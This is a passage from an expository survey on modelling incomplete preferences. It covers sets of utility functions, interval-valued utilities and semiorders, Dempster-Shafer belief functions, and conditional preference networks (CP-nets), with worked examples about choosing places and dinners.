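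The utility of a whole history also need not be a sum of rewards for separate steps, as the example of promises showed. Planning with arbitrary utilities over histories is intractable, whereas planning with rewards is efficient. As a compromise, Drago and colleagues look for rewards whose sums come close to a suitable set of utilities, and they prove a limit on how much this approximation can change the set of best policies.

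### Learning several utility functions

Benavoli and colleagues show how a system could learn several utility functions from a person's choices. She may select several options from each menu, which means that she can't choose between them. The system starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, for each function, and then rules out the combinations of curves that don't fit her selections. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it makes these combinations less probable instead.

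In their example, the options are points on a line, and a simulated person has two hidden utility functions. Offered the points 2.8 and 6.8, she selects only 6.8, because it is better on both functions (9.47 and 3.05, against 7.25 and 1.79). Offered 5.2 and 6.8, she selects both, because 5.2 is slightly worse on the first function and much better on the second (9.1 and 8.88). After 100 such choices among 60 options, the system had learned two curves close to the hidden ones, up to a stretching that preserves the order of the options. The simulation shows that the method works when the system is given the number of functions and the rule that the person follows, but nobody knows either of these about a real person.

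Benavoli and colleagues apply E-admissibility only to the two functions, not to weighted averages of them, and this can change which options a person is predicted to choose. Suppose a person can choose between A, B and a place D that scores 5.8 for both freedom and security. If her only functions are those for $w = 0.4$ and $w = 0.6$, she rejects D, because B is worth 6 at $w = 0.4$ and A is worth 6 at $w = 0.6$. If all the weights in between count too, she accepts D, because at $w = 0.5$ it is worth 5.8 and A and B are worth only 5.5. The two sets of functions represent the same preferences between pairs but lead to different choices from the three places. A system that learned her preferences between pairs correctly could therefore still predict her choices wrongly.

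Lotteries can reveal strength of preference, which choices between sure outcomes do not. If she has a single utility function, an observer can offer her A or a lottery between the place that scores 8 on both counts and the place that scores 3 on both, and vary the probability of the better place to find where she switches. Seven questions are enough to find that probability to within 0.01, because each answer halves the remaining range. If she has a set of functions, the observer has to find both ends of a range, here 0.4 and 0.6, which takes up to twice as many questions. She must also be able to say that she cannot choose. If she has to pick one, the observer sees only that her choices become erratic between 0.4 and 0.6, which noise around a single switching point could also explain.

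More outcomes make the difference much larger. A single utility function for $n$ outcomes has $n-2$ unknown numbers once we have fixed its zero and unit. With three outcomes, an observer never needs more than three functions to represent the person's preferences. With four or more, the observer might need any number of functions, because the cone of acceptable exchanges can have any number of flat sides, or a curved surface. The observer can then only approximate the cone by asking a finite number of questions, unless they assume in advance that the person has, say, two functions, or that the functions are all weighted sums of freedom and security.

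In sequential settings, each reward function in the set has the same ambiguities as an ordinary reward function. Potential shaping lowers the return by an amount that depends only on the starting state, so the observer can shape each reward function with its own potentials without changing how the agent compares policies from that state. With two reward functions, the observer therefore has two unknown numbers for every state instead of one.

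Even with perfect data about her preferences, an observer could not tell what she cares about. The two utility functions at the edges of her set have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so each mixes freedom and security. An observer who recovered both would know which exchanges she accepts, but could not conclude that either function is one of her values.

Danan and colleagues note that the same set could also describe someone with complete preferences that the observer has only partially identified. If her weight is really 0.55, further questions will reveal that she prefers A to B. But if her preferences are incomplete and it takes the whole range of weights to represent them, an assistant that keeps asking until it finds a single weight will settle on one she does not have.

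## Interval-valued utilities

A set of utility functions can have infinitely many members. A simpler way to leave some options unranked is to give each option an interval-valued utility, which consists of a lower number $\underline{u}(x)$ and an upper number $\overline{u}(x)$. For the person whose weight on freedom lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the obvious interval for a place runs from the lowest utility it has under any of these weights to the highest:

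| Place | Interval |
|---|---|
| A | [5, 6] |
| A+ | [5.6, 6.4] |
| B | [5, 6] |
| B+ | [5.6, 6.4] |

Two rules turn intervals into preferences:

- Overlap rule: she prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when $\underline{u}(x) > \overline{u}(y)$, so that the whole of $x$'s interval lies above $y$'s.
- Endpoint rule: she ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$ exactly when $\underline{u}(x) \geq \underline{u}(y)$ and $\overline{u}(x) \geq \overline{u}(y)$.

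Neither rule recovers her preferences from the table. All four intervals overlap, so the overlap rule ranks nothing, not even A+ above A. The endpoint rule does rank A+ above A, but it also treats A and B as equally good and ranks A+ above B.

Both rules fail because the intervals don't record which weight produced each number. A is worth 5 when freedom has weight 0.4, and B is worth 5 when it has weight 0.6. A+ is worth more than A at every weight, but the overlap rule compares the lowest value of A+ with the highest value of A, which come from different weights.

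The two rules err in opposite directions. If $U$ is the set of utility functions that produced the intervals, then

$$\underline{u}(x) > \overline{u}(y) \;\implies\; u(x) > u(y) \text{ for every } u \in U \;\implies\; \underline{u}(x) \geq \underline{u}(y) \text{ and } \overline{u}(x) \geq \overline{u}(y).$$

An assistant that uses the overlap rule may therefore miss some of her preferences, but it will never attribute a false one to her. If it uses the endpoint rule, it will identify all of her preferences but may also attribute false ones to her.

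Averaging intervals also loses information. A coin toss between A and B is worth 5.5 at every weight, but the average of their intervals is [5, 6]. She prefers the toss to a place worth 5.4 at every weight, but neither rule ranks the toss higher.

### Just-noticeable differences

The overlap rule comes from attempts to describe people who cannot notice small differences. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, rejected the usual assumption that indifference is transitive. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, repeats Luce's example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If 401 cups range from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before, she is indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefers the first to the last.

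Luce called preferences of this kind a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later gave a definition with three conditions:

- She does not prefer anything to itself.
- If $x \succ x'$ and $y \succ y'$, then $x \succ y'$ or $y \succ x'$.
- If $x \succ y$ and $y \succ z$, then for any other option $v$, either $x \succ v$ or $v \succ z$.

They proved that, for a finite set of options, her preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there are a utility function $u$ and a positive threshold $\delta$ such that

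$$x \succ y \iff u(x) > u(y) + \delta.$$

The threshold $\delta$ is called the just-noticeable difference, a term from the psychology of perception. The threshold rule is the overlap rule with intervals of equal length, from $u(x)$ to $u(x) + \delta$.

Requiring intervals of equal length excludes some preferences. Suppose a person ranks three versions of A by their security but cannot rank B against any of them. This violates the third condition, because she would have to prefer the best version to B or B to the worst. Fishburn (1970), in *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals*, allowed the lengths to differ and called the resulting preferences interval orders. The three versions of A could then have the exact utilities 1, 2 and 3, while B has the interval [0, 4]. An interval order must satisfy only the first two conditions.

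Thresholds can also explain the small-improvement pattern, in which a person prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. Let A be worth 0, B 0.6 and A+ 1.2, with a threshold of 1. She notices that A+ is better than A, but the other two differences are too small to notice. On this account, she has a complete underlying ranking that she cannot fully perceive. The small-improvement argument then fails because it assumes indifference is transitive.

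In 1959, Luce proposed a different model of imperfect discrimination, a rule for choice probabilities that has the Boltzmann formula as a special case. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational person, someone with a fixed threshold never picks a noticeably worse option.

### A pattern that the overlap rule cannot represent

Adding B+ defeats the threshold explanation. Suppose she prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but cannot rank either version of A against either version of B. Under the overlap rule, her two preferences require

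$$\overline{u}(A) < \underline{u}(A^+) \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{u}(B) < \underline{u}(B^+).$$

Since she does not prefer A+ to B, we also need $\underline{u}(A^+) \leq \overline{u}(B)$. Since she does not prefer B+ to A, we need $\underline{u}(B^+) \leq \overline{u}(A)$. Together these give

$$\overline{u}(A) < \underline{u}(A^+) \leq \overline{u}(B) < \underline{u}(B^+) \leq \overline{u}(A),$$

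so $\overline{u}(A)$ would have to be less than itself. No choice of intervals can produce this pattern, whatever their lengths. It violates the second condition for a semiorder, which requires her to prefer A+ to B or B+ to A.

Asking about four places instead of three therefore better separates incomparability from an inability to notice small differences. Someone could still defend the threshold explanation by letting the threshold vary with the pair of options, since a free place may be harder to compare with a secure one than with another free place. But a model with a separate threshold for every pair can fit any strict preferences that contain no cycles, so a good fit would be no evidence for it.

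### Nested intervals

The endpoint rule can represent all four places correctly if we choose different intervals. Since adding a constant to one function in a set does not change the preferences that the set represents, we can keep only the functions for the weights 0.4 and 0.6 and add 1 to the second:

| Place | Utility at weight 0.4 | Utility at weight 0.6, plus 1 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
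| A | 5.0 | 7.0 | [5, 7] |
| A+ | 5.6 | 7.4 | [5.6, 7.4] |
| B | 6.0 | 6.0 | [6, 6] |
| B+ | 6.4 | 6.6 | [6.4, 6.6] |

Both endpoints are higher for A+ than for A, and for B+ than for B. In every other pair, the secure place's interval lies inside the free place's interval, so its lower endpoint is higher and its upper endpoint is lower. The endpoint rule correctly leaves these other pairs unranked.

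The constant makes the second function at least as high as the first for every place, so the lower endpoints all come from the first function and the upper endpoints from the second. Comparing endpoints then amounts to comparing places at the same weight. The same method works for any two utility functions on a finite set of options. Conversely, the lower and upper endpoints are two utility functions. The endpoint rule can therefore represent exactly those preferences that two utility functions can represent.

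Adding 1 to the function for weight 0.4 instead would give A the interval [6, 6] and B the interval [5, 7] without changing her preferences. A's utility would then seem precise and B's vague, the reverse of how they seem now, so the intervals do not measure how unsure she is about each place.

Someone with three conflicting concerns may need more than two numbers for each option. Suppose she scores places as good or bad on freedom, security and climate, and ranks one place at least as high as another only if it is good in every respect in which the other is. Let $x_i$ be good only on concern $i$, and let $y_i$ be good on everything except concern $i$. She cannot rank $x_i$ against $y_i$, so at least one endpoint must be higher for $x_i$. There are three such pairs but only two endpoints, so the same endpoint must be higher for $x_i$ in two of the pairs, say the first and second. She prefers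 $y_1$ to $x_2$ and $y_2$ to $x_1$, so the values of that endpoint must satisfy

$$x_1 > y_1 \geq x_2 > y_2 \geq x_1,$$

which is impossible.

### Intervals from incomplete evidence

Denœux and Shenoy (2020), in *An interval-valued utility theory for decision making with Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, derive interval-valued utilities from axioms modelled on those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They represent beliefs with the belief functions of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, which can be less precise than probabilities. A belief function divides a total weight of 1 among *sets* of outcomes. Weight on a set represents evidence that the outcome is in the set, without indicating which member it is.

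For example, suppose A's utility will be 7.5 if its economy recovers and 4.5 if it doesn't. Someone with no evidence puts all the weight on the pair {recovery, no recovery}. She then hears a forecast of recovery from a source she thinks has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, and which tells her nothing if it is unreliable. She moves 0.2 of the weight to recovery alone and leaves 0.8 on the pair. Her degree of belief in recovery is now 0.2, the weight that definitely supports it. Its plausibility is 1, because none of the weight rules it out.

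In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, we measure an outcome's utility by finding an equally good lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Denœux and Shenoy do the same for sets of outcomes, but their reference lotteries can be imprecise as well. Such a lottery puts some weight on the best outcome, some on the worst, and the rest on the pair of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weight on the best outcome alone gives the set's lower utility, and adding the weight on the pair gives its upper utility. If $m(S)$ is the weight on a set $S$, the interval for a whole prospect is

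$$\Big[\sum_S m(S)\,\underline{u}(S),\ \sum_S m(S)\,\overline{u}(S)\Big].$$

Denœux and Shenoy use the endpoint rule to compare these intervals. One of their axioms ranks a reference lottery at least as high as another when both the belief in the best outcome and its plausibility are at least as high. The rule is therefore an assumption about how people deal with ambiguity that does not follow from the other axioms. If the reference lotteries have ordinary probabilities, each set gets a single number and the theory coincides with an earlier one by Jean-Yves Jaffray, which ranks every pair of prospects.

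To find the utility of a set, Denœux and Shenoy suggest a pessimism index, which is the weight a person gives to the worst outcome in the set, with the remainder going to the best. The index can itself be an interval. If hers runs from 0.5 to 0.8, the pair of outcomes for A has the interval

$$[\,0.8 \cdot 4.5 + 0.2 \cdot 7.5,\ \ 0.5 \cdot 4.5 + 0.5 \cdot 7.5\,] = [5.1,\ 6.0].$$

If B is worth exactly 5.5, she cannot rank it against A before the forecast. Afterwards A's interval is [5.58, 6.3], so she prefers A. Even weak evidence can thus let her rank options she could not rank before. In this example, any source with more than a one-in-six chance of being reliable would be enough.

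The pessimism index gives every known outcome a precise utility, because a known outcome's best and worst cases are the same. So it can explain why someone cannot rank A against B when she doesn't know what will happen to A's economy, but not when she knows all the scores and is torn between freedom and security.

The theory also ranks some prospects that other theories of imprecise belief leave unranked. Suppose a second country has the same possible scores as A, and she knows nothing about its economy either. Both countries then have the interval [5.1, 6.0], so she is indifferent between them, and one more point of security in either would make her prefer it. Bewley's rule requires one option to be better on every probability distribution she considers possible. Under that rule, she could not rank the two countries even after the improvement, because either economy might recover while the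 other did not. Denœux (2018) notes in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* that methods developed for imprecise probabilities also work with belief functions, so a person with such beliefs does not have to use the endpoint rule. One reason to use it here is that she has the same evidence about both countries, and that evidence gives her no reason to turn down the improvement.

### Eliciting and using intervals

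An observer can find the interval for a known option, such as A, using lotteries between two reference places, one that scores 8 for both freedom and security and one that scores 3 for both. Suppose the person has a preferential gap between A and the lottery when the probability of the better place is between 0.4 and 0.6. The lotteries at these two probabilities are worth 5 and 6, so A's interval is [5, 6]. Fixing the utilities of the two reference places puts all her utility functions on the same scale, so the width of the interval is no longer arbitrary.

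But she would give the same answers about B. Questions about one place at a time produce the intervals in the first table, and neither rule can recover her preferences from those intervals. The observer also has to ask her to compare places, for example whether she prefers A+ to A and whether she prefers A+ to B.

The pessimism index takes less work to elicit. If a prospect is worth either 4.5 or 7.5 and the person has no idea which, the observer can look for the highest sure utility she would definitely give up for it and the lowest one she would definitely prefer to it. Answers of 5.1 and 6.0 give an index from 0.8 down to 0.5, and the observer can then calculate intervals for every other prospect. This assumes she is equally cautious about everything, but she might take risks with a holiday that she would not take with her safety.

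The right rule depends on what the intervals mean. If separate inspectors have estimated the utility of each place, and each estimate could be wrong in either direction regardless of the others, $x$ is certain to be better than $y$ only when their intervals do not overlap. The overlap rule is then correct, though the pairs it leaves unranked reflect missing information about the places and may not reflect gaps in anyone's preferences. The endpoint rule suits intervals whose lower ends all come from one cautious way of evaluating the options and whose upper ends all come from one hopeful way.

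When the meaning is unclear, an assistant can still use the overlap rule to shorten a list. A place that scores 4 for freedom and 5 for security has the interval [4.4, 4.6], which lies entirely below A's. The assistant can drop that place without consulting the person and ask only about the four places whose intervals overlap.

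## Conditional preference networks (CP-nets)

Sets of utility functions and interval-valued utilities both attach numbers to every option, which is a lot of work when options have many features. For example, a product with 20 two-valued features comes in more than a million versions. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, replaces the numbers with general statements such as "with fish, I prefer white wine to red".

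Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, which first appeared in 2004, define a CP-net as

- a set of features, each with a finite number of possible values;
- arrows to each feature from its parents, which are the features that affect the person's preferences over its values;
- a table for each feature, which ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values.

Each ranking in a table holds all else equal. If a table ranks value $x$ above $x'$ when the parents have the values $u$, then

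$$(u, x, y) \succ (u, x', y)$$

for every combination $y$ of values of the remaining features. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He did not mean that every round table was better than every square one, only that it was better than a square table of similar height, wood and price.

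An arrow in a CP-net means that a person's preferences over one feature may depend on the value of another, not that one feature causes the other. Once we know the values of a feature's parents, no other feature affects her preferences over it. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) argues that in a causal graph, a feature's children, meaning its direct effects, play this role. It examines which preferences are compatible with what a person knows about causes, whereas a CP-net represents whatever dependencies her preferences have.

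### A dinner with one arrow

Suppose a diner chooses a main course and a wine, and her wine preference depends on the main course. Boutilier and colleagues use a similar example with soup.

| Feature | Main course | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | | fish over meat |
| Wine | fish | white over red |
| Wine | meat | red over white |

Changing one feature at a time gives four comparisons. The wine table ranks fish with white above fish with red, and meat with red above meat with white. The first row ranks fish above meat whichever wine comes with them, so fish with white beats meat with white, and fish with red beats meat with red. By transitivity,

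$$\text{fish, white} \succ \text{fish, red} \succ \text{meat, red} \succ \text{meat, white}.$$

The three rows therefore rank all four dinners. They also imply that the main course matters more than the wine, although nobody asked the diner about this. Fish with red, which has the wrong wine, ranks above meat with red, which has the wrong main course, because "fish over meat" applies even when the wine is red.

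The main course outweighs the wine only because her preferred wine changes with the dish. The arrow alone does not make the parent more important. If she preferred white wine with everything, the network would not rank fish with red against meat with white, because the first has the worse wine and the second has the worse dish.

Someone who says she prefers fish to meat may be imagining each dish with the wine that suits it. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, describe a diner who prefers fish if the wine is white and meat if it is red, and who also prefers white wine with fish and red with meat. The dish and the wine are then each a parent of the other, so the arrows form a cycle. The network ranks both matching dinners above both mismatched ones, but it does not rank fish with white wine against meat with red.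 No acyclic network can represent these preferences.

There are 24 ways to rank the four dinners without ties, and 16 of them satisfy an acyclic network. The other eight put both matching dinners above both mismatched ones, or the reverse. Goldsmith and colleagues note that the share of rankings that satisfy an acyclic network becomes exponentially small as the number of two-valued features grows.

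Cyclic networks can also be inconsistent. If the diner wanted the wine to match the dish but the dish to clash with the wine, she would prefer fish with white to fish with red, fish with red to meat with red, meat with red to meat with white, and meat with white to fish with white. Boutilier and colleagues prove that this never happens in an acyclic network, because at least one complete ranking always satisfies its tables. They expect acyclic networks to be enough for most applications, since a cycle implies that its features are equally important, which they think is unusual.

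### Freedom and security as separate features

Now let the features be political freedom and material security, each either high or low. The person prefers high to low for both, and neither preference depends on the other feature, so the network has no arrows. A place that is both free and secure is best, and a place that is neither is worst.

The other two places are "free but poor" and "secure but unfree". Moving from the second to the first improves freedom but worsens security, and moving the other way does the reverse. No series of improvements leads from either place to the other, so they are incomparable.

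The same network can represent A, A+, B and B+ if the values are scores out of ten and she prefers higher scores. It ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, and leaves every version of A incomparable with every version of B. The overlap rule for intervals cannot represent this pattern.

Boutilier and colleagues count one option as preferred to another if it ranks higher in *every* complete ranking that satisfies the network's tables. Ignoring ties, two rankings satisfy the tables for freedom and security, one with "free but poor" second and the other with "secure but unfree" second. A CP-net therefore compactly describes a set of ordinal utility functions, one for each ranking.

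On this definition, two outcomes are incomparable when the network contains too little information to rank them. The CP-net is the same whether the person has a preference she hasn't mentioned or no preference at all, so an assistant that needs to know which is true has to ask her.

A table can also record that someone is indifferent between two values, or leave them unranked, and the consequences are very different. Suppose a diner doesn't mind whether she has fish or meat, but still wants the matching wine. If the main-course table records indifference, then

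$$\text{fish, white} \succ \text{fish, red} \sim \text{meat, red} \succ \text{meat, white} \sim \text{fish, white},$$

which is a contradiction. If the table leaves fish and meat unranked, there is no contradiction, and the network just ranks the two wines for each dish. Indifference is the stronger claim, because it requires fish and meat to be equally good even with the same wine. What she probably means is that fish with white is as good as meat with red. To record this, we can merge the two features into one with four values.

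### Finding the best option

In an acyclic network, we can find the best option by going through the features one at a time, parents before children, and giving each feature its best value given the values already chosen for its parents. For the first diner, we choose fish and then white wine. With 20 features, the procedure takes 20 steps, and we never have to compare two options.

The procedure works because we can start from any other option and reach the same result by changing each feature, in the same order, to its best value given its parents. Each change is an improvement, so the result is preferred to every other option. The procedure also works when some values are fixed in advance. If the restaurant has only red wine, we keep the wine fixed and choose fish.

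Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this procedure to display medical records. A physician's CP-net specifies how to present each part of a record, depending on what else is on the screen. At first the system hides the CT scan and shows an X-ray divided into segments. If a reader enlarges part of the scan, the system keeps that choice fixed and goes through the network again. It now shows the X-ray without the segments and adds a summary of the physician's notes.

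The procedure can fail when a restriction links several features. If no available place is both free and secure, the network's best option does not exist, and the person has to choose between two options that are incomparable in the network. If some tables are incomplete, there may also be several options that no other option beats. Boutilier and colleagues extend the procedure to list these options one at a time, and finding each new one takes about as long as finding the first.

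### Comparing two options

Deciding whether one given option beats another is much harder, because it involves finding a chain of improvements between them. Boutilier and colleagues prove that in an acyclic network, $x$ beats $y$ exactly when such a chain leads from $y$ to $x$, with each improvement changing a single feature.

In one of their examples, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course. She wants fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, and she wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. Does she prefer meat, fish soup and red wine to fish, fish soup and white wine? She does, because of this chain:

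| Step | Main course | Soup | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | fish | fish | white |
| 1 | fish | vegetable | white |
| 2 | fish | vegetable | red |
| 3 | meat | vegetable | red |
| 4 | meat | fish | red |

The first and last dinners have the same soup, but the soup has to change and change back, because red wine is an improvement only with vegetable soup. A search that changes the main course first arrives at meat, fish soup and white wine. This is the best dinner, so no change can improve it and the search has to start again.

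The network ranks every pair of these eight dinners except one. Meat with vegetable soup and white wine has the wrong soup and the wrong wine for that soup, while fish with vegetable soup and red wine has only the wrong main course. The wrong main course is worse than either of the other faults alone, but the tables do not determine whether it is worse than both together.

How hard the search is depends on the shape of the network. For features with two values each, the main results are as follows:

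| Network | Difficulty of deciding whether one option beats another |
|---|---|
| No feature has more than one parent, and there are no cycles | Easy: time grows at most with the square of the number of features |
| No loops even if we ignore the arrows' directions, and few parents per feature | Manageable: time grows as a power of the number of features |
| At most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
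| Any network, including cyclic ones | PSPACE-complete |

*Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) improves on the first result with a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of features. Goldsmith and colleagues proved the last result. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete ones.

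Goldsmith and colleagues prove their result by turning planning problems into CP-nets. Each action in a planning problem changes something and is possible only under certain conditions, just as a switch to red wine is an improvement only with vegetable soup. A chain of improvements is therefore like a plan, and finding one can be as hard as planning in general. It is equally hard to decide whether two options are incomparable, even in a network without contradictions, or whether a cyclic network contains a contradiction.

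Checking whether an option is unbeaten is easy if all combinations of features are available. Any chain from that option to a better one must begin with a single improvement, so we only need to look at each of the option's features once. If some combinations are unavailable, the chain may pass through options that the person cannot have, and Goldsmith and colleagues show that checking whether an available option is unbeaten is then PSPACE-complete too.

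These results describe the worst case for large networks. Ten two-valued features give only 1,024 options, and a computer can search them all.

A shop listing its products also needs less than a full comparison, because it only has to avoid putting a product above one that the customer prefers. In an acyclic network with complete tables, Boutilier and colleagues order two products by finding the features on which they differ but for which all features further up the network match. If one product has the better value on all of these features, it can safely go first. If each product is better on some of them, either order is safe. Like Aumann's single utility function, the resulting list is consistent with the customer's preferences but also ranks products that she has not ranked.

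### Learning a CP-net from comparisons

The most useful question for learning a CP-net compares two options that differ in only one feature, a pair known as a swap. For example, learning that someone prefers white wine to red with fish fills in one row of the wine table. When the tables are complete, they rank the two options in every swap, so forcing a choice between them does not record a preference the person lacks. Any two options that the CP-net leaves unranked differ in two or more features.

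A forced choice between "free but poor" and "secure but unfree" is much less useful. Someone who prefers more of both might pick either, so an observer can't tell from her choice how she would answer a swap. Most recorded choices are of this kind, because real products, places and chatbot answers usually differ in several ways at once. So an observer who wants to learn a CP-net will usually have to design the questions rather than rely on everyday behaviour.

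The answers to all possible swaps determine the network uniquely, provided that we draw an arrow only where the parent makes a difference. A CP-net has no numbers, so nothing like potential shaping leaves part of it undetermined. Learning the network is difficult because the observer must ask enough questions to discover the arrows as well as the tables.

Suppose a diner prefers red wine except with a cold fish dish in summer. An observer starts with a hot meat dish in winter and changes only the type of dish, only its temperature, or only the season. The diner chooses red every time, so the observer concludes that her wine preference doesn't depend on any of the three. To rule out such exceptions for one of 20 two-valued features, the observer would have to ask about it in all $2^{19}$ combinations of the other 19, which is more than half a million.

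Once the observer finds one situation in which she chooses red and another in which she chooses white, the observer can change half of the features that differ between them and see whether her answer changes. Repeating this locates a parent in at most five questions when there are 19 candidates.

Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, measure the difficulty by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension. Here this is the largest number of swaps whose answers could come out in every possible combination. The number of questions needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to it. With $n$ two-valued features and complete tables, the dimension is $2^n - 1$ if a feature may have any number of parents, and at least

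$$(n-k)\,2^k + 2^k - 1$$

if no feature has more than $k$. For 20 features, the first number is over a million, while the second is 75 when $k = 2$. Limiting the number of parents therefore makes learning far more practical, but it is also an assumption that can be wrong. With $k = 2$, no network could represent the diner with the cold fish dish, whose wine preference has three parents.

Alanazi and colleagues give a method for learning networks where no feature has more than one parent, and prove that it needs close to the smallest possible number of questions. They also extend it to networks with a higher limit on the number of parents. Under certain assumptions, the one-parent method still works when some answers are wrong or missing. An earlier method by Frédéric Koriche and Bruno Zanuttini needs fewer questions when many features are irrelevant, but it also requires the person to look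 at a proposed network and point out a mistake in it. Alanazi and colleagues think simple comparisons are easier to use in practice.

Learning from existing records is harder unless the records consist of swaps. According to Alanazi and colleagues, even checking whether a given network agrees with a set of recorded preferences is NP-hard when features can have two parents and the options in each pair differ in at most two features. If the records are swaps and the number of parents is limited, a learner can efficiently find a network that is probably close to the right one. Alanazi and colleagues also mention a method by Joshua Guerin and colleagues that accepts comparisons of any kind and lets people answer that they prefer neither option.

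### Trade-offs, risk and extensions

CP-nets rank the values of each feature but do not record how much better one value is than another, so they cannot represent trade-offs. A place that scores 7 for freedom and 8 for security is slightly less free than A and much more secure. If the person's weight on freedom lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the place is worth at least 7.4 to her and A at most 6, so she prefers the place. But a CP-net with freedom and security as separate features leaves the two incomparable, because each is better on one feature. Some incomparability in a CP-net therefore reflects the limits of what CP-nets can express rather than gaps in the person's preferences.

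CP-nets also cannot fully represent attitudes to risk, which Boutilier and colleagues set aside along with sequences of decisions. The tables for freedom and security do not determine whether she would accept "free but poor" in place of an even chance of the best place and the worst. That depends on how far apart the places are in utility, and the tables constrain only the order of the utilities.

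TCP-nets extend CP-nets with statements about which features are more important. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (2011) and *Introducing Variable Importance Tradeoffs into CP-Nets* (2013) develop this extension. If freedom is more important than security, "free but poor" beats "secure but unfree". Importance can also depend on other features, so that security comes first for someone with children and freedom for someone without. But a more important feature outweighs a less important one however large the differences are. With scores as values, A would beat the place that scores 7 and 8, which she prefers to A. Goldsmith and colleagues note that their hardness results also apply to TCP-nets.

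UCP-nets put numbers in the tables, and an option's utility is the sum of one number per feature. They can represent trade-offs, but they rank every pair of options, so they can't represent incomplete preferences.

*Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* attaches probabilities to the tables instead, to describe either a group or one person whose preferences are uncertain. The network then gives the probability that one option beats another. Some pairs of options can still be left unranked. If everyone prefers more freedom and more security, the probability that "free but poor" beats "secure but unfree" is zero, and so is the probability of the reverse. The model assumes that the rows of the tables are independent, which is often unrealistic for groups. If half the diners are vegetarians, the people who want vegetable soup will mostly be the same people who want a vegetable main course,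 but the model treats the two preferences as unrelated.
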